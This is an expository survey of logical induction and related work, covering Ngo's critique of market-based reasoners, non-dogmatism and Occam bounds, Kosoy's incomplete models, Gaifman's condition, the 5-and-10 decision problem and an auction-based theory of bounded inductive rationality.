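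The contrarian buys 0.8 shares of the mispriced claim and makes 64 cents on average. It also sells 0.2 shares of each of the 20 claims it is wrong about, but at a fair price, so on average it breaks even on them. The contrarian is less accurate than the conformist, with a total squared error of 0.80 against 0.64, yet it is the only one of the two to make money.

A theory can make perfect predictions and still be false. As one commenter noted, you can make Ptolemy's model of the heavens as accurate as you like by adding epicycles, the small circles on which its planets move, even though the epicycles don't exist. Two traders that always make the same predictions and place the same bets earn the same amount in the market, whatever their programs assume about the planets.

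Ngo prefers to use a model's degree of truth to decide how far we should trust it over habits and intuitions that don't rest on any model. If our best theories of something are bad, we are better off following traditions that have worked, even if nobody knows why. We should act on very good theories even when doing so seems strange. Another use for degrees of truth would be to give truer models more influence on what we do, but models compete for influence too. Ngo doesn't have a precise way to tell traders with models from traders without them.

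Commenters on Ngo's 2024 essay doubted that degrees of truth are necessary. One argued that a Bayesian can get the same effect with hidden variables that remain uncertain even when you know every physical fact.

A more technical objection is that LIA doesn't have wealth in Ngo's sense. He describes a market where successful traders grow richer and so gain more power to move prices. A commenter replied that the budgets in the 2016 paper only limit losses, and that any computable list of traders would work, so a trader's share of the total budget is arbitrary and doesn't measure its merit.

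The objection is right about success, since winning money doesn't increase a trader's weight in LIA. But losing money does reduce it, by about half for each additional dollar lost.

This is an odd measure of a theory's merit, because it also counts possible losses on unsettled bets. If a theory's predictions take a century to check, a trader that keeps betting on them can lose as much influence as one whose predictions have failed.

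### Improving theories and inventing them

Ngo mainly objects that Bayesianism largely leaves out the construction of theories, which he thinks is most of the work in science. A single bit of evidence can halve the number of remaining theories, so he argues that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one useful bit towards unifying quantum physics and general relativity, we would have solved the problem many times over. A commenter answered that physicists already have many consistent theories of quantum gravity in the various forms of string theory. If so, the shortage in this case may be of evidence rather than theories.

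Ngo also criticises Solomonoff induction for avoiding the problem by listing every computable model. LIA does much the same with its list of traders, whose order is fixed regardless of what happens in the market. If a trader based on general relativity is number 10^30, it joins the market on day 10^30, whether or not astronomers have already noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Invention can still happen inside a trader. A trader's program might study past prices, look for errors, and design a new strategy every day, which would make it more like a scientist than a theory. The market would reward programs that do this well, but it would still only be selecting among ways of inventing theories, which doesn't explain what makes one way better than another. Logical induction explains how a reasoner can choose well among the strategies it is given, including strategies for finding new theories,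 but it accounts for where good strategies come from only by listing all of them.

Ngo considers several changes that might help, such as letting existing traders influence which new ones join each day. But this alone wouldn't let new traders in LIA inherit credibility from old ones, as new theories do. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and added an unseen planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. In both cases the revised theory deserved most of the trust that Newton's had earned, although it contained something new.

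Ngo therefore suggests that traders could give money to each other. A successful Newtonian trader could fund one version that includes Neptune and another that includes Vulcan, then see which made a profit. Traders could also invest in one another, so one could build on another's ideas without reproducing them in its own program. Ngo isn't sure whether these changes would add anything important or only restore details that the original theory was right to leave out.

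Traders that fund other traders add little in the long run. Suppose one efficient trader funds a fixed group of others. A single program could contain all of them, divide the money by the same rule and make the same bets. LIA's list already includes this program, so the criterion protects the market against the whole group. But the list might not reach the combined program for an extremely long time, whereas a trader already in the market could fund a promising new idea the next day. Funding would therefore affect how soon the reasoner learns, which the criterion doesn't measure.

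The market Demski later sketched in *Market Logic I* is closer to Ngo's description. Its traders can spend only their own money, so richer traders have more influence. A new trader joins every day with some starting money, and all traders may revise their strategies however they like.

An economy limited to 1 dollar in total can still fund a new trader every day if the starting amounts shrink fast enough, for example from half a dollar to a quarter, then an eighth. But the 30th trader would then start with about a billionth of a dollar, and would have to double its money 20 times to own a tenth of a cent. However good its theory was, it would have almost no effect on prices for a long time unless a richer trader funded it.

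## Whether such reasoners learn from observation and from examples

Ngo's and Demski's examples involve markets that learn about planets and starlight, but Garrabrant and colleagues designed theirs to learn about proofs. The 2016 paper covers only logical uncertainty, not uncertainty about events such as a coin toss you did not see. Several of its theorems still apply to observations, because the criterion stops a logical inductor from permanently ruling out anything its axioms allow.

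### Never ruling out a consistent theory

A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the axioms don't refute it, and below 1 if they don't prove it. This property is called *non-dogmatism*. The proof uses the trader described earlier, which spends at most a dollar buying ever more shares in a sentence whose price sinks toward zero.

A theory can have infinitely many axioms, and it isn't enough for each of them to have a positive probability. If a reasoner gave every axiom of set theory a 99% chance, independently of the others, the first 1,000 would all be true with a probability of only 0.004%, and the whole theory would have probability 0. *Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. If a program can list sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that are jointly consistent with the reasoner's axioms, there is a fixed ε above 0 such that

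$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_n) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Otherwise a trader could buy shares in longer and longer conjunctions as their prices fell past 50 cents, 25 cents and so on.

The *Occam bounds* say more about how low a price can go. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For each logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute satisfies

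$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) \ge C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)}.$$

Similarly, the price of a sentence that the axioms don't prove stays at least this far below 1. For example, one claim might say that 1,000 coin tosses all land heads, and another might give a particular sequence with no pattern. A program of perhaps 50 bits can print the first claim, so its minimum price is about C × 10^−15. A program that prints the second needs about 1,000 bits, so its minimum price is about C × 10^−301. The actual prices may be much higher, and C may be extremely small.

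### Predicting a sequence of bits

To use a logical inductor as a predictor, we can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that the axioms never mention, and read bₙ as "the nth observation is a 1". The observations 01101 then correspond to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". After those five observations, the probability that the next one is a 1 is

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}_\infty(011011)}{\mathbb{P}_\infty(01101)}.$$

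Garrabrant and colleagues compare this predictor with Solomonoff's, which uses the *universal semimeasure* M. Suppose you choose a program for a universal computer by tossing coins. M(σ) is the probability that its output begins with the string σ. It is a "semi" measure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. The theorem is that some constant C above 0 satisfies

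$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma) \quad \text{for every finite string } \sigma.$$

This limits how badly the logical inductor can predict. Suppose a 10-bit program prints the observed sequence, and C is $2^{-100}$. The inductor then gives the observations a probability above $2^{-110}$, however many there are. This probability is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct bit, so fewer than 110 of those can be 50% or less, and at most 723 can be 90% or less.

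The reverse doesn't hold, because no constant multiple of M is at least as large as $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ on every string. For example, suppose the nth observation, bₙ, records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. A program can list the claims "bₙ is true exactly when the nth sentence is", and they are consistent with the axioms. By uniform non-dogmatism, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore gives a positive probability to all of them being true. If they are, the observations encode a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. M gives the set of such sequences probability zero, because otherwise a program with access to coin tosses could print one with positive probability, which is known to be impossible.

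This also explains why you can't get a good reasoner about arithmetic by conditioning M on more axioms every day. The probability that M assigns to all the axioms being true together goes to zero, so the conditional probabilities may go wrong.

However, M has one practical advantage over $\mathbb{P}_\infty$. No program can compute either exactly, but a program can approach M(σ) from below, so at any time you know that M(σ) is at least a certain value. A logical inductor's price on day n may be above or below its limit, and you can't tell which. The comparison also assumes that the logical inductor's prices have reached their limits before it receives the first bit.

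### Observations as new axioms

A logical inductor can learn from observations while it is still thinking by conditioning its daily prices on them. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be absurd. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12.

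Even so, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, because a trader can make a conditional bet by combining ordinary ones. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 50, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.6 shares of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is false, the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, it gains 40 cents when φ is true and loses 60 when φ is false, just as if it had bought φ for 60 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original ones.

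The result extends to a sequence of sentences if an efficient program can list them and the reasoner conditions on the first n on day n. A logical inductor that starts without any axioms can become a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on its axioms in this way.

In principle, the sentences could also be observations, such as b₁, then "not b₂", then b₃. But an efficient program has to list them, and no program can list the results of truly random coin tosses (except with probability 0). Releasing the results through the deductive process doesn't help, because that has to be computable too. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could build a logical inductor that receives a random bit every day, but leave this outside the scope of the paper.

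### Learning part of a pattern

Kosoy leaves out the formal logic and applies the betting argument directly to observations, including random ones. After each observation, her forecaster outputs a probability distribution over everything that could happen from then on.

Some forecasting methods, including Bayesian ones, are guaranteed to work if one of their hypotheses is true. That assumption is often unrealistic, because such a forecaster needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses, so the world would have to be simpler than the forecaster. Other methods assume nothing about the world and are guaranteed only to do about as well as their best hypothesis. They usually work only for short-term forecasts, because the forecaster needs to see enough results to learn from.

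Kosoy instead assumes that the world has some simple features, however complicated it is otherwise. An *incomplete model* predicts some features of the observations and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a *convex* set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, which means that any mixture of the set's members also belongs to it. For example, suppose a sensor outputs 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it malfunctions and picks one of these at random. Each value then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. The incomplete model contains every distribution with this property.

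Her main theorem is that, for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every true model on the list. This holds even if an adversary controls everything the models leave open and can see the forecasts.

To prove this, Kosoy constructs gamblers for each model that profit if the forecasts disagree with the model. Suppose the forecaster gives a sensor reading of 0 only a 2% chance, but every distribution in the model gives it at least 10%. A gambler can then pay 2 cents for a share that pays $1 if the reading is 0, and is therefore worth at least 10 cents on average under the model. Such a bet always exists when a forecast lies outside a convex set of distributions, but may not exist if the set isn't convex. For example, suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. A forecast of 50% is wrong in both cases,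 but no single bet against it makes money on average in both.

Because the observations are random, a gambler with a good bet can still lose money through bad luck. Kosoy therefore uses bets whose average profit is at least a fixed fraction of the difference between their best and worst results. The gambler also places a new bet only when its open bets can change its total by at most 1 dollar. If the forecasts kept disagreeing with a true model by a fixed margin, this gambler would make unlimited money with probability 1. The forecaster prevents this, so the disagreement shrinks to zero.

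These guarantees also cover forecasts further ahead. In the sequence where every second bit repeats the one before, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the two bits in a pair will match, even if the pair is 50 places ahead and it can't predict either bit. The choice of forecaster depends on how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable, so you have to decide that first. Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation this takes, and the proof only shows that a suitable forecaster exists.

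### Even bits and odd bits

Bayesian reasoners can fail to learn part of a pattern even when the pattern is very simple. For example, a reasoner might start with two equally likely hypotheses about a sequence of bits numbered from 0. The first is that the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered ones are coin tosses, and the second is the reverse. If every bit turns out to be 0, each even bit doubles the odds of the first hypothesis and each odd bit halves them. The probability of the first hypothesis then swings between 50% and 67% forever, and the reasoner never becomes certain that the even bits are all 0.

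The same problem arises for any Bayesian predictor P. Suppose every even bit of a sequence is 1 and every odd bit is whichever value P gives the lower probability. Another predictor, H, predicts every odd bit correctly but gives each even bit a 50% chance of being 1. A reasoner that starts with equal confidence in P and H will never learn that the even bits are all 1.

Suppose P already predicts every even bit with certainty, but gives the correct odd bits only 40%. For each pair of bits, P gives what happens a probability of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and H gives it 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. P's odds therefore fall by a fifth with every pair:

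| Pairs seen | Probability of P | Forecast that the next even bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 62% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 20 | 1% | 51% |

The reasoner started with a predictor that was always right about the even bits, but lost confidence in it because of the odd bits.

H can do more damage. Suppose P gives each odd bit 50%, and a new version of H agrees with P about most of the even bits. H's odds then double with every pair, and the reasoner soon trusts it almost completely. If H now gives the next even bit only a 10% chance of being 1, the reasoner also forecasts about 10%. This mistake cuts H's odds by a factor of 10, but the next four odd bits multiply them by 16. H can therefore make the same mistake repeatedly without losing the reasoner's trust.

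In Kosoy's market, a gambler that bets only on the even bits prevents this. Like the gambler that bet on repeated bits, it profits whenever the price of "the next even bit is 1" is too low, and H's success with the odd bits doesn't affect these profits. So the price must approach a dollar.

A Bayesian could reply that this is a problem only when the reasoner gives the truth no prior probability. If the reasoner had included a third hypothesis that combined P's even bits with H's odd bits, it would have learned the whole sequence quickly. Solomonoff's method includes every such computable combination. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of it learns to predict bits that follow a computable rule, even if the bits between them don't.

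This is a good answer for Solomonoff's method as it stands, but the method succeeds because it includes such a wide range of hypotheses. Suppose no program can compute the odd bits, and you add one uncomputable hypothesis that predicts them correctly. That hypothesis can then mislead the reasoner about the even bits, just as H did. A market still learns the even bits if you add the same hypothesis as another gambler with a limited budget. This difference matters for any reasoner that can't consider every relevant hypothesis.

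### The next swan and every swan

A gambler can teach the market that the next even bit will be 1, but it is harder to teach a logical inductor that every even bit will be. Suppose its prices cover swans as well as arithmetic, and consider the law "every swan is white". Its limiting prices might look like this:

| White swans | Price of "these swans are all white" | Price of the law | Probability of the law after seeing these swans |
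|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 dollar | 10 cents | 10% |
| first 10 | 20 cents | 10 cents | 50% |
| first 100 | 13 cents | 10 cents | 77% |
| limit as the number grows | 12 cents | 10 cents | 83% |

The last column is the price of the law divided by the price of the observations. Each white swan makes the law more probable, so the reasoner learns from examples, but in this case its confidence never goes above 83%.

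Different prices could bring it closer to 100%, but it could never reach 100%. Take the claims "swan 1 is white", "swan 2 is white" and so on, and add "some swan is not white". A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these claims, and no finite number of white swans rules out a later black one. The claims are therefore consistent, so by uniform non-dogmatism the logical inductor must give a positive probability to all of them being true together. This is why there is a gap of 2 cents in the last row. Uniform non-dogmatism is also why a logical inductor gives set theory a positive probability.

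In a world where all these claims are true, the black swan's number is larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. Logicians call such numbers *nonstandard*, and the axioms of Peano arithmetic can't exclude them.

Gaifman proposed a condition in 1964 that would close the gap:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\text{for every } x, \phi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi(0) \wedge \phi(1) \wedge \dots \wedge \phi(n)).$$

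This is *Gaifman inductivity*, one of the desiderata that logical inductors don't meet.

Logical inductors also treat mathematical laws in this way. By provability induction, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to trust that the axioms yield no contradiction in proofs of any given finite length. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has a limit strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

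Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if an efficient program can list inconsistent theories, the reasoner learns to distrust the nth theory on the list by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to have been found by then. So when the reasoner trusts that a theory is consistent, it is not just assuming so because it hasn't yet seen a contradiction.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about a program that runs forever, when Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does. The reasoner learns to expect, on day n, that the program won't stop within f(n) steps, but it always assigns some probability to the program eventually stopping.

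The difference comes from how the criterion values shares. A trader that buys shares in the next case is paid each time a case is confirmed. A trader that keeps buying shares in the law may never be paid, because an exception could always turn up later, so its possible losses grow without limit.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable reasoner can learn every true law from its examples and remain non-dogmatic, even if its probabilities are only weakly coherent. If such a reasoner becomes certain of every true law whose cases a program can check, it must also become certain that some other true statements are false.

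*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a shorter argument that no market can be fully coherent in the limit and also satisfy Gaifman's condition for every sentence. Coherence alone gives the correct probability, 0 or 1, to every arithmetical claim that a program can check. By Gaifman's condition, a claim that something holds for every number then gets 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The same reasoning applies each time another "there exists" or "for every" is added in front, so the probabilities would match the truth for all of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic can define the limits of any computable sequence of prices, so it could then define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

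The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic that could serve as the design for a learning machine. Its language had to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities had to be accessible in some sense, ideally computable. Mercier and colleagues show that these aims conflict if the language includes arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues show that Gaifman's condition follows from the basic laws of probability if you assume that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only things being talked about. Gaifman and Marc Snir suggested in 1982 that it is enough for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences to be definable, since these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language Putnam wanted, because such sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers.

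If certainty is required only about what the axioms prove, a program can compute coherent probabilities *in the limit*, by making guesses that eventually settle on the right values. One method is to go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already accepted. A program can't always tell whether there is a contradiction, but it can accept a sentence provisionally and revise its choices if it finds one. This gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and mixing several such assignments produces values in between.

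No coherent probabilities over arithmetic can be more accessible than this. As Benson-Tilsen pointed out, no program can compute them. A program also can't approach them all from below, as it can with M. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1, so approaching both from below would let the program compute each to any accuracy.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are coherent and computable in the limit, so they are as accessible as possible. But Mercier and colleagues consider this level of access useless to finite beings, because you never know how close the current price is to its final value, or whether it is above or below. nostalgebraist made much the same complaint about the logical induction criterion.

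Some researchers would like to find a computable probability function that isn't logically omniscient but still learns logic in some sense. They don't discuss logical inductors, whose daily prices are a natural candidate. A program can compute these prices every day, and they come to reflect provable relationships between sentences long before anyone finds the proofs. Logical inductors therefore provide part of what these researchers want, but they don't answer the complaint about speed, since nobody can say how long the learning will take.

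### Bets that nothing settles

Another approach changes what a share in a general law pays. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction makes no use of the relationship between a law and its cases. This is a little too strong, because coherence ensures that a law's limiting price is never higher than that of any of its cases. However, logical induction does not satisfy the other direction of Gaifman's condition.

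They also object that a logical inductor depends on a formal theory someone chose for it, without explaining why anyone should trust that theory. They would prefer the reason to be that traders who rely on the theory make a lot of money.

The market for a falsifiable claim, like "every swan is white", doesn't need a formal theory. It pays the holder of a share a dollar immediately and takes it back if a black swan appears. A similar rule for more complicated claims would use a computable payment that changes from day to day and settles at 1 dollar if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no such rule can work for all claims with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists". The statement "the payment settles at 1 dollar" needs only three layers, so the rule would translate every four-layer claim into a three-layer one, which they show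 would contradict Tarski's theorem.

They therefore use the game described earlier, between the holder of a share and an opponent. A share in "there is an x" works like an option, because the holder can exchange it for a share in any finite list of cases. A share in "for every x" works like an obligation, because the opponent chooses the cases. As before, the main theorem is that a claim's price approaches $1 if some program can always win when it plays as the holder.

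This theorem seems too strong for a computable market. If "for every x there is a y" is true, a program can always win as the holder by searching for a suitable y. If it is false, some x has no suitable y, and a program with that x written into it can always win on the other side. Prices would therefore settle at the correct value for every claim of this form, including "this program halts on every input". But no computable sequence of guesses can settle on the correct answer to that question for every program.

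The likely gap is that the rules let players pass indefinitely, to give them time to work out their next move. An opponent who is bound to lose can pass forever, in which case the holder is never paid. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also defeat holders who need more time to find a winning move.

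## Whether the same mechanism can learn to act well

A logical inductor outputs probabilities, so it needs a further rule to choose actions. The obvious rule is to use the market's prices to estimate each option's payoff if the agent takes it, then take the option with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this rule can fail forever, even when the decision is about as easy as possible.

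### Five dollars or ten

Every day an agent chooses between a 5-dollar note and a 10-dollar note and keeps the one it takes. If $A_n$ is its choice on day n and $U_n$ is what it receives, the agent takes the 5 when

$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10),$$

and otherwise takes the 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that makes this agent settle on the 5. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to keep the first estimate at 5 dollars and the second near zero. The estimate for the 10 is false, but the agent never takes the 10, so the trader never loses a bet on it.

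Suppose "the agent takes the 10" costs 1 cent. "The agent takes the 10 and receives 10 dollars" should also cost 1 cent, but the rich trader keeps its price at a tenth of a cent. The conditional probability of receiving 10 dollars is the ratio of these prices, so it is only 10%. A better trader can bet against this conditional probability and would gain 90 cents a share if the agent took the 10. When the agent takes the 5, the bet is canceled and nobody wins or loses anything.

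Provability induction doesn't help, even though "if the agent takes the 10, it receives 10 dollars" is a theorem. The price of this theorem approaches a dollar, so the price of "the agent takes the 10 and doesn't receive 10 dollars" approaches zero. But the price of "the agent takes the 10" may also approach zero, and then the ratio of these last two prices can be anything.

Sam Eisenstat pointed out in the comments that a market would get this problem right if its prices followed the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day and gave proven sentences a probability of exactly 1. The two prices in the example would then have to be equal. This works only if someone has proved what the 10 pays before the agent has to choose, and logical induction is meant for cases without such a proof.

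Garrabrant's example is a worst case, so it doesn't show that LIA with an ordinary list of traders would make this mistake. When a commenter raised a similar doubt, Eisenstat replied that researchers can seldom work out exactly how a logical inductor behaves, so they have to rely on worst cases. The commenter also suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the price of each option above some minimum. Eisenstat explained that it isn't enough for the market to expect that the agent might take the 10, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes it.

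### Forcing the agent to explore

Garrabrant considers an agent that takes any option whose price falls below a small threshold ε, such as 1 cent. If the market priced "the agent takes the 10" at half a cent, the agent would take the 10, and a trader that had bought the share would make a large profit. The price therefore can't stay below the threshold, and the agent ends up taking the 10 occasionally, on days the market can't predict. Each time, the misleading trader loses money on its false estimate. The agent learns to prefer the 10, and the share of days on which it takes the 5 keeps returning to ε or less.

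The agent must keep trying options it has good reason to think are bad. If it tries each one with a probability of 1% per decision, it will take each about 10 times in 1,000 decisions, and even one attempt could be disastrous.

Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because an option may have different results when the agent takes it on purpose. Suppose the agent also receives up to 100 dollars for being *expected* to take the 5:

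$$\text{payoff in dollars} = A_n + 100 \cdot \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5).$$

With a threshold of 1 cent, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually takes | Price of "takes the 5" | Payoff from the 5 | Payoff from the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 | 99 cents | 104 dollars | 109 dollars |
| the 10 | 1 cent | 6 dollars | 11 dollars |

Taking the 10 pays 5 dollars more in either row, so the agent learns to take it and earns 11 dollars a day. An agent that usually took the 5 would earn 104 dollars a day. The agent can't discover this by exploring, because the market can't predict which days it will explore, so the price is the same whichever note the agent takes.

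The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to copy its move. The opponent can't predict a random defection, so the agent profits from each one and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, which leaves both worse off.

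Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. Each day the agent sees a fair coin that a very powerful predictor can't see. On heads, the agent receives up to 100 dollars extra, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the 5 on tails. The best policy is to take the 10 on heads and the 5 on tails, which pays 110 and 5 dollars, or 57.50 on average. But the agent learns to take the 10 every time and averages 10 dollars, because tails brings no bonus and, on heads, it can no longer change what it would have done on tails. A Bayesian could go back to its beliefs from before the toss and choose a policy for both outcomes at once. Garrabrant says that nobody knows how to do this under logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no such prior.

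Perhaps the agent should replace its conditional estimates with separate estimates of what *would* happen if it took each option. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that anyone whose two kinds of estimate differ is open to a Dutch book. But he admits that agents who rely on conditional estimates do silly things in the Troll Bridge puzzle, so he looks for ways to keep the two concepts distinct while requiring their values to agree. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes that each agent in a sequence learn from what other agents in the sequence did and what various traders predicted.

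### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead of probabilities. Its agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. For each problem, it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given, so the agent has no conditional estimates for a trader to distort.

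A *hypothesis* in this theory recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward $r_t$ it will get in round t. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions. First, it must not keep overestimating its rewards:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

Second, it must have a good reason to ignore any hypothesis that keeps promising more than its own estimate. It can get one only by testing the hypothesis, which means doing what the hypothesis recommends in some set of rounds M. If $h_t$ is the promise in round t, the hypothesis has the record

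$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t).$$

If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record must fall toward minus infinity over those rounds. The agent can therefore reject promises of high rewards forever only if the hypothesis's total shortfall in tests grows without limit.

These conditions solve the problem of the two notes. Let a reward of 1 stand for 10 dollars, and suppose the agent keeps taking the 5 and estimating 5 dollars. The hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 10 dollars" predicts a higher reward every day, so the agent has to test it. The prediction is correct in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, the agent's estimate is therefore 10 dollars, and by the first condition its average reward must approach 10 dollars.

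If the agent used the simpler rule of following whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test, without promises, the choice of test rounds could make a bad hypothesis look good. Suppose the agent may take any number on a list as its reward. One hypothesis recommends the largest number. The other recommends the *smallest* number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first on lists like 0.2 and 0.4, and the second on lists like 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 a round and the second earns 0.6. Promises correct for this. The first hypothesis promised 0.4 on the poor lists and earned that much, and it promises 0.9 on the rich ones, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it.

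Testing at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on randomness that the environment can't predict.

### Three rounds of an auction

An auction can meet both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance in each round. The allowances to any one hypothesis must add up to infinity over time, but the total paid out in allowances, averaged over all rounds so far, must shrink to zero.

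Take three hypotheses about the two notes. "Five" recommends the 5 and promises 5 dollars, "Ten" recommends the 10 and promises 10, and "Bluff" recommends the 5 but promises 10. Each receives an allowance of 1 dollar after round 1, 50 cents after round 2, 33 cents after round 3, and so on. If they start with 6, 4.50 and 8 dollars, the auction goes like this:

| Round | Five: wealth, bid | Ten: wealth, bid | Bluff: wealth, bid | Winner | Reward |
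|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00, 5.00 | 4.50, 4.50 | 8.00, 8.00 | Bluff | 5 |
| 2 | 7.00, 5.00 | 5.50, 5.50 | 6.00, 6.00 | Bluff | 5 |
| 3 | 7.50, 5.00 | 6.00, 6.00 | 5.50, 5.50 | Ten | 10 |

Before allowances, Bluff loses 3 dollars in the first round and 1 dollar in the second because it pays more than the 5-dollar note is worth. By round 3, Ten has enough to outbid the others. It pays 6 dollars, receives 10, and enters round 4 with 10.33 dollars. From then on it can bid the full 10 dollars it promises.

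Bluff's allowance keeps accumulating, so in round 228 Bluff can bid 10 dollars as well. If Bluff wins ties, the agent takes the 5 dollars in that round and Bluff loses another 5. Bluff then needs until round 33,618 to save enough for its next test, and until about round 5 million for the one after that.

The allowance provides the exploration needed for the 5 and 10 problem. If a hypothesis kept promising more than the agent's estimate but never won again, the allowance would increase its wealth until it could bid its whole promise. That bid would be higher than the agent's estimate, which is impossible because the estimate is the highest bid.

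The agent doesn't overestimate for long, because whenever its estimate exceeds the reward, the winning hypothesis loses the difference. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the total overestimation is at most the starting wealth plus all allowances. In the example, this limit comes to about 41 dollars after 1,000 rounds, or an average of 4 cents a round.

Wealth therefore works here as Ngo wanted it to work in a market of theories. A hypothesis that delivers what it promised can keep bidding, and one that does better than its bid gains influence, whereas winning never increases a trader's weight in LIA. The agent also only has to compare bids, so it doesn't need to search for a fixed point.

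If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs more time than that only by a factor that can grow as slowly as you like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent can't run within the same limit if it often has a choice and estimates less than the maximum reward. Otherwise one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, even though it kept promising more than the agent's estimate.

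### What the agent learns to earn

Suppose that in every round an efficient program can identify an option and a minimum reward $L_t$ that the agent gets whenever it takes this option. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$. The proof applies the argument about the 10-dollar note to a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$.

This result covers some problems that standard decision theory can't handle. In one of them, option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all logical truths would know its choice in advance. But it would also know that the other option paid more, so it should switch, which contradicts its knowledge of what it will choose. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids this contradiction because it learns only from rewards it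 receives. B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it and A pays 0.5, so the share of rounds in which it takes A approaches 1.

A second theorem covers options whose rewards no efficient method can predict better than by their averages. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as it would by always taking such an option. For example, suppose it can take either a known amount $x_t$ or the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. If these digits are pseudorandom, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will earn more than that on average in the long run, however the agent picks its test rounds. The same is true of any promise below 0.5, so the agent's estimate must eventually reach about 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends and promises exactly $x_t$ keeps the estimate at $x_t$ or higher. The agent can earn this much only if it nearly always takes the digit when $x_t$ is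 below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for lotteries that are truly random.

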